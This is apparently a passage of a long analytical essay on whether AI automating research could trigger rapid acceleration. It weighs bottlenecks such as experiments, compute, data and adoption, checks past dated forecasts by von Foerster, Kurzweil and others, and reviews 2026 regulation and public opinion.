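Suppose an ordinary drug takes five years of work before human trials, then seven years of trials and review. If AI made the first part instant, the drug would arrive after seven years instead of twelve, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast. If better candidates meant that one drug in five passed its trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each would take as long as before.

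How much experiments limit progress varies by field. Mathematics needs none, while particle physics needs expensive machines that take years to build.

### Computing power for AI experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If thinking can replace experiments, a growing number of researchers could keep speeding up progress without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments in the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 but include only 27 yearly observations, because some of the companies are young.

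In one study, when the cost of computing fell by 1 per cent relative to researchers' wages, companies used about 2.6 per cent more computing per researcher. This elasticity of substitution of 2.6 suggests that computing and researchers are good substitutes, so a fixed supply of chips need not stop an acceleration.

Another estimate counts experiments instead of units of computing. A test on a small model may not show what works on a large one, so companies may need experiments close to the size of their best models. Computing became much cheaper over the period, but the best models grew so fast that experiments near their size became more expensive. This estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments at about zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

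Both results are fragile. The more hopeful figure falls to 0.9, just below the threshold of one, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. The less hopeful one depends on their assumption that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. They took that ratio from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing that year and final training runs took 10 per cent. An error in the ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu describe their findings as inconclusive.

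The choice between the two measures depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, but it is unclear how far this will work as models grow. AI researchers might get better at making such predictions.

### Data and human judgement

Earlier language models learned mainly from internet text. Chan and his co-authors cite an estimate that the supply of this text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own checked attempts, so a shortage of text is no longer decisive. In biology, a correct answer may have to come from a laboratory, which brings back the previous bottleneck.

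Researchers disagree about how far better algorithms reduce the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that attributes most algorithmic progress to methods that make better use of data, and an essay arguing that most of this progress came from better data. If the essay is right, AI researchers would need to keep finding or making good data to sustain that progress.

Human judgement is another slow step, and it is harder to measure. Computers can solve huge systems of equations almost instantly, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people still decide which equations to solve and which hypotheses to test. AI is getting better at such decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which the Claude model of April 2026 made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per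 cent for models released in 2025.

Choosing the next step in a project is easier to test than choosing a project worth doing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading AI agents produced in open-ended research. Another AI system wrote a paper that passed peer review, but for a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. Both results concern whole papers, so we can learn little from them about which part of the work the agents did badly. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

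### Adoption by firms and public bodies

A discovery raises collective intelligence only when people use it. In the 2025 story, people adopt the equipment easily because employers, insurers and governments give it away. Real organisations have to buy a tool, check that it is safe, train their staff and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this can take decades where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital program that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital may therefore have good reason to test such a program slowly.

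Nine in ten executives in the survey reported that AI had no effect on their firm, which fits this account, though the tools of the time may also have been less useful for ordinary business than for coding.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative. But they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adopt it and change than on its capabilities. They disagree with those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and also with those who treat today's institutions as fixed. They think the analysis should start once a bottleneck is found. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, they want to know which trials could safely be faster and what prevents more testing by computer simulation.

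This position statement announces a new research organisation and contains few measurements of how fast institutions can change. Its argument is most convincing for medicine, schools and government. It applies much less to research inside an AI company, which can use a new model to help develop the next one almost immediately, without waiting for a hospital or ministry to adopt it. Slow adoption could therefore hold back the broad acceleration in the 2025 story while the company kept using its models to develop better ones, although slower sales would leave it less money for chips.

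### Ways round a bottleneck

Supporters of faster acceleration reply that researchers will find ways round these limits. The evidence for this varies a great deal:

| Reply | Evidence so far | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Choose experiments better | Small AI models can predict some results for large ones | That such predictions will keep working as models grow |
| Simulate experiments | Software predicts the structure of many proteins | That simulation can replace trials in people |
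| Build more laboratories | Money and overlapping trial stages sped up Covid vaccines | That ordinary research can get similar treatment |
| Buy more chips | World AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months | That spending can keep growing as fast |
| Automate the slow tasks as well | Machines have taken over more tasks for decades | That they can take over all the essential ones soon |

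Simulation works best where scientists already understand the system. A program can predict how a bridge will bend because engineers know the physics, but nobody has a complete model of how a new drug will affect a human body. To build one, researchers would need more of the experiments that simulation is meant to replace. OpenAI's protein designs, for instance, still needed laboratory tests to show which ones worked.

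More laboratories would let researchers run more tests at once, but would not shorten a test that must follow patients for five years.

Investment could loosen limits on equipment, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the revenue of AI companies has roughly tripled each year, though outside investors still fund most of the companies' spending. Growth at that pace cannot continue indefinitely. If spending on AI started at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year while output stayed the same, it would absorb the whole economy in just over four years. New factories and power stations also take years to build, so adding equipment is slower than improving software.

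Forethought finds plausible ways for the software loop to get round both a fixed supply of chips and long training runs. But in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note it describes as rough, it also calls the shortage of computing one of the strongest objections to expecting such an explosion. Models like that of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues show that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome bottlenecks, but whether it will be fast enough has to be measured.

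### How a bottleneck would show in data

When one step holds back the rest, its share of spending tends to rise as the other steps become more productive. Farming's share of the economy shrank as it became far more productive, because people did not want proportionally more food. In the example of analysis and experiments, each task starts with half the budget. If analysis becomes ten times as plentiful and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, analysis falls to about 9 per cent of the budget and the rest goes to experiments. If the elasticity is 2, analysis rises to about 76 per cent.

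The same test could work for AI companies if they published how they divide their research budgets. When a company runs many more AI researchers but spends a shrinking share of its budget on them, something else is limiting progress.

Experiments would give a more direct answer. A company could randomly assign more researchers to some teams and more computing to others, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI researchers to make this cheaper. An even cheaper option is for managers to estimate how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would nearly double progress, the two are poor substitutes for each other.

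Waiting times would also help identify the slow steps, especially outside AI. If AI produces drug candidates faster than laboratories can test them, the queue for testing will grow, and so will the time from a finished design to its first test result.

The best public clue suggests that AI research has not hit a tight bottleneck so far. The share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding models has risen a hundredfold, which suggests that the company still found extra AI labour worth paying for. But the share may have started near zero, and in the 100-week project, too, most of the benefit comes before the slow step begins to dominate.

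## How dated forecasts of acceleration turned out

Several forecasters have predicted dates for the acceleration, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. Such checks are valuable because a forecaster can adjust a curve to fit past events but not future ones.

### Infinite population by November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics expert at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Most animal populations level off because their members compete for food and space, but von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. In their feedback loop, collective intelligence helps the population grow, and the larger population adds to collective intelligence.

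They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In von Foerster's forecast, each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before 2026.87. From 1960, the first doubling would take about 33 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8. The loop strength is about two, since a population twice as large adds four times as many people each year. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, close to von Foerster's birthday on 13 November, and has a margin of 5.5 years either way, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

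| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades, the formula predicted too few people. In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn predicted that it would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). But in 1987 *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The actual population fell below the formula's prediction in the mid-1990s. For October 2026 the formula gave about two trillion people, but the actual population was about 8.3 billion, by the estimate in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

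The population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and birth rates then fell, but the population was so far above the formula's curve that the slowdown took about 30 years to bring it below. In 1990, the formula's prediction was still slightly too low. The formula had also done better than the demographers' own projections in the 1960s and 1970s, according to an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall described in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Its accuracy over several decades therefore did not show that the feedback was still working.

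Von Foerster and his colleagues defended their date by pointing out that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That is true in years, but their curve doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that. Critics objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, which is a minimum loop time. The formula breaks that limit only in its last year and a half, but it becomes implausible much earlier. By 2001 it required world population to grow by about 3.8 per cent a year, as fast as Kenya's around 1980, when it was among the fastest-growing in the world.

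Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. His article was partly an argument for halving the birth rate. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), though mostly because of families' own decisions rather than the central control mechanism he imagined.

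### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much broader forecast in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. He added that success attracts more resources, which speeds up the growth further. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but he expected another to replace it.

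His best evidence was a plot of the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend had continued through several changes of method, from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This is good evidence about computing, but it does not isolate the effect of the feedback, because spending on computer research also rose.

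Kurzweil claimed that the overall pace of progress was doubling every decade, so 25 years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate. His figure works if the pace doubles at the start of each decade, giving ten years at twice the 2001 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times. If the pace rises smoothly, 25 years bring only about 67 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

Kurzweil put the whole twentieth century at about 25 years of progress at the 2001 rate, so with smooth doubling the world should have made that much progress again by about 2015. That is hard to believe, because the years from 2001 to 2015 brought smartphones and a cheap method of editing genes, while the twentieth century brought aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power, computers and the discovery of DNA's structure. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* made a similar objection to his claim that the twenty-first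 century would bring 20,000 years of progress, using a little arithmetic to argue that the claim was wildly wrong.

### How a list of milestones can create a trend

Kurzweil also relied on the shrinking gaps between major events. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, the emergence of *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and new technologies now appear within a few years of each other. But people remember the recent past in more detail, which can itself make the gaps appear to shrink. A historian who picks one great event from each of six distances into the past (a million years ago, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10) will find gaps that shrink from 900,000 years to 90 and converge on the historian's own lifetime. A historian in 1500 who chose events the same way would have found history converging on 1500. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made this point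 in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*.

Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists from different sources, which show much the same trend. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled another list independently, and a curve fitted to it reaches a singularity around 2027. The agreement is unlikely to reflect one person's taste, but all the lists come from people living at about the same time, who may share a habit of dividing the recent past more finely than the distant past. A better test would define milestones so that someone could identify them without knowing their dates.

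The physicist Theodore Modis is one of Kurzweil's main critics, but he used a similar method. In work he reviews in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), he collected 28 milestones from 13 sources, assumed they were equally important, and calculated the complexity of each from the time until the next. Closely spaced milestones therefore count as highly complex, so any bias in the list biases the result. He fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve, which levels off, to these complexity values.

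According to Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, the exponential curve implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none came. The S-curve puts the next one around 2033. However, Modis chose which events counted as milestones, and a supporter of acceleration could nominate the smartphone, gene editing or language models. In 1983, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins predicted a transformation in human thought for 2021, which also left room for judgement. An admirer could count ChatGPT, which appeared late in 2022, as a near miss.

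Modis's test is also stricter than Kurzweil's law requires. Modis (2012) wrote in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the exponential trend required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. By Kurzweil's own figures, the law required only about a fifth of that century's progress in 2025.

### A few dated predictions

Predictions about computers and their use are easier to check than milestones. The table also includes one from Good's 1965 paper, which predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

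| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine before 2001 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: Moore's law ends by 2019 | Transistor counts were still rising in the mid-2020s, though more slowly |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, around 2023 | An $800 graphics card performed about 4 × 10^13 a second at ordinary precision |
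| Modis: at most about eight times as many transistors per chip as in 2012 | About 30 times as many by 2023 |
| Modis: internet use outside the US and EU pauses at 33% | About 70% by 2025 |
| Kurzweil: AI can do everything a human can by 2029 | Still open |

Kurzweil was right that computing would keep improving quickly as its methods changed, but he overestimated the pace. The card comes closer to the brain's computing power if we count the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use, but it still falls short.

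Modis's errors show how hard it is to find the ceiling of an S-curve in advance. By his own calculation, an S-curve differs from an exponential by only 15 per cent when it has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. Before that point the data contain little information about the ceiling, so the forecaster largely has to assume it. Modis made his chip curve level off by the late 2020s. He was right that no physical trend stays exponential for ever, but forecasters cannot work out from this when growth will slow.

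Kurzweil's predictions about everyday life were less accurate. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised volunteers to assess the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They judged about a quarter true or weakly true and about half plainly false. Kurzweil expected people to have nearly given up paper books and to routinely use displays built into their glasses, which engineers could build but most people did not want to wear.

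His best-known dates are still in the future. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that he expects AI to match everything people can do by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it by 2045. The 2029 date seemed extreme for many years, but by November 2026 it fell between the dates that the AI Futures Project and Erdil gave for similar milestones. Even if AI does match people by 2029, that will not confirm a law covering all technology since the origin of life.

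### Huebner's declining rate of innovation

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, used another list to argue that innovation was slowing. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 developments from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873, and American patents per person peaked around 1915. He projected that if the decline continued, innovation per person would return to the level of the Dark Ages by about 2024.

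Huebner's measure, the number of innovations per year divided by world population, is closer to research productivity than to the pace of progress. World population grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6 billion in 2000, so the measure would have fallen by more than three-quarters even if the number of innovations each year had stayed the same.

The futurist John Smart replied that historians' lists leave out much modern innovation because it consists of improvements hidden inside machines. Kurzweil objected that the choice of events was arbitrary, although critics say the same of his own milestones. The patent trend also reversed. American inventors received about 0.5 patents per 1,000 people in 2019, up from roughly 0.4 in 1915, although changes in patent law and practice may explain part of the rise. Huebner and Kurzweil reached opposite conclusions from similar kinds of evidence, so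 lists of great events are a weak basis for either conclusion.

### The 2002 report on converging technologies

The American government also took up a version of the idea. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report that Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging. It argued that scientists in all four fields could increasingly study and build things at the scale of molecules, so each field would provide tools for the others. The report predicted that this would greatly improve people's mental and physical abilities, and suggested that humanity might become like a single connected brain.

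*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002) listed about twenty possible benefits over the next 10 to 20 years. Wearable sensors that monitor health, software agents and easier communication between speakers of different languages have all arrived in some form. Fast connections between brains and machines were supposed to transform factories, cars and armies, but brain implants remain experimental and have mainly helped people with paralysis. Scientists have also not made the human body much more durable or easier to repair.

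Most of the forecasts that came true needed little more than software and small electronic devices, while most of those that failed required changes to the body, which involve surgery, trials and years of observation. The four fields helped each other but still advanced at different speeds. The report also made its promises conditional on the right decisions and investments, so its editors could blame any failure on a lack of support.

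### The 2025 story against the real 2025

The Millennium Project's story, written a year later, combines the same four fields and includes a school course called BANG, for bits, atoms, neurons and genes. The project did not offer the story as a prediction, but Glenn advises futurists to work out why they were wrong and adjust their view of how the world works.

The actual figures below come mainly from the United Nations, the International Telecommunication Union, the International Energy Agency and industry surveys. The figures for wearables and cars are rough.

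| Measure | The story's 2025 | The world around 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People connected to the network | Nearly 70% | 74% used the internet |
| People using its wearables at least weekly | 44% | Probably under 10% for smartwatches, fitness bands and smart glasses |
| Food that is genetically modified | At least 50% | Modified crops grew on about 13% of cropland |
| Cars running on hydrogen, electricity or natural gas | Nearly 56% | Under 10% |
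| World population | 7.8 billion | 8.2 billion |
| People over 60 | 2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Solar power satellites | 5 | None |

The connection figure is close, but the network differs from the one the Millennium Project imagined, which was a continuous virtual reality that no longer relied on text and images. The real internet still consists largely of text, images and video. Most people reach it through a phone, which can do much of what the fictional clothing did.

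The car figure was nearly impossible to reach in the time available. About a quarter of new cars sold in 2025 were electric, but annual sales of all new cars equal only about 6 per cent of the cars on the road. Even if every new car had been electric, it would have taken about ten years to reach 56 per cent.

The forecasts about food depended more on public acceptance. In the story, 20 years of safe experience convinced most people to accept genetic modification. In reality, farmers in some countries grow modified soya, maize and cotton on a large scale, but the European Union allows its farmers to grow only one modified crop. Factories in the story also produce meat from stem cells on a massive scale. Glenn had proposed this at a conference in Mozambique in 2000 and complained that people laughed at it. The idea was sound, since Singapore approved the first sale of such meat in 2020, but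 production remains tiny, and Italy and several American states have banned sales.

Its account of software agents was more perceptive. In the story, personal agents are part of so many systems that nobody can tell who is giving instructions and who is answering questions. Agents form alliances across companies and countries faster than officials can follow, and people fear that computers will surpass them. That emphasis was unusual in 2003, and it fits a world in which Claude leads a quarter of the AI research at Anthropic, its developer.

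The scenario forecast that machines and people would become more intelligent together, through supplements, lessons and brain science. In it, scientists in 2025 still only claim they can build "real artificial intelligence". It leaves out the method that worked, which was to train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and then on problems with checkable answers. Experts update the scenario's great database, while a language model learns from text that people wrote for other purposes. The scenario's feedback loop depends on billions of people learning faster, but the fastest feedback in 2026 was inside a few companies.

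### Can governments slow science down?

The story claims that regulations arrive too late, that banned work moves abroad, and that international attempts to slow science fail. The European Union's AI Act supports the first claim. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the law in 2024. A case from reproductive medicine supports the second. In 2016 a team led by a New York doctor announced the birth of a baby with DNA from three people, after carrying out part of the treatment in Mexico because American rules did not allow it.

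The third claim is too strong. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have phased out almost all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Many countries ban cloning babies, and no case has been confirmed, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. After He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, other scientists condemned the work and a Chinese court sent him to prison. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them.

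The ozone treaty had three advantages: few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, and scientists could detect violations in the air. A laboratory developing weapons is much easier to hide, and the weapons treaty has no inspection system. AI has some features of each case. Training the most advanced models takes large data centres, which are hard to conceal, but once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them.

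Public resistance also had more effect than the story predicted, as happened with genetically modified food. Modis argues more broadly that society tends to bring runaway trends under control, and gives road deaths, AIDS and population growth as examples. These trends all slowed, so they cannot show how often such control fails.

### Three stories of control, reform and backlash

The Millennium Project wrote three other stories in which society tries to restrain science. In "The World Wakes Up", a man kills 25 million people in 2021 with a virus he modified using common software and a kit stolen from his university. Governments respond by giving ISTO, the body behind the shared database, power to regulate research, and the UN Security Council enforces its decisions. ISTO ends several dangerous lines of work. Companies cooperate because following the rules protects them from lawsuits and lowers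 their insurance costs. Science may slow down a little, but progress remains fast. Stopping lone attackers without constant surveillance is harder, and some officials want to combine school software with security monitoring.

"Please Turn Off the Spigot" is the memoir of Jacobo Minskov, a Brazilian scientist who becomes a campaigner. After terrorists use published research to make a deadlier virus, he helps create an international commission that issues permits for risky experiments and can indict scientists. The commission becomes corrupt, partly because its members expect jobs at the laboratories they review. Minskov helps expose it, and a new commission starts work with public audits and AI software to detect self-dealing. The story ends before anyone knows whether the reform works.

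In "Backlash", 187 countries agree in 2015 that scientists should regulate themselves. A golden age follows, until one country uses an engineered disease to win a border dispute. In 2024 almost the same group of countries creates a global commission, which does badly. Scientists choose safe topics or move to places with looser rules, the economy slows and poverty rises. The regulators also depend on advice from the people they are supposed to regulate.

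Most of the pressure for control in these stories follows disasters involving disease. In 2026, many people wanted restraint on AI although it had caused nothing comparable. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults held that view. In a September Quinnipiac University poll reported by Our World in Data, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

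Some of this concern reached schools and courts. Education Week reported in September that New York City had banned elementary and middle school pupils from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all pupils. In the 2025 story, however, ambitious parents push for more technology in schools and protests achieve nothing.

In November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued five AI developers to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. Two months earlier, the Associated Press had reported a suit by chatbot subscribers, who alleged that company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. None of the three stories includes the risk that companies could break competition law by slowing down together.

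International control was still at an early stage. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Six countries and ten companies supported the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed two weeks earlier, but neither the United States nor China signed it. According to The Next Web, its signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.
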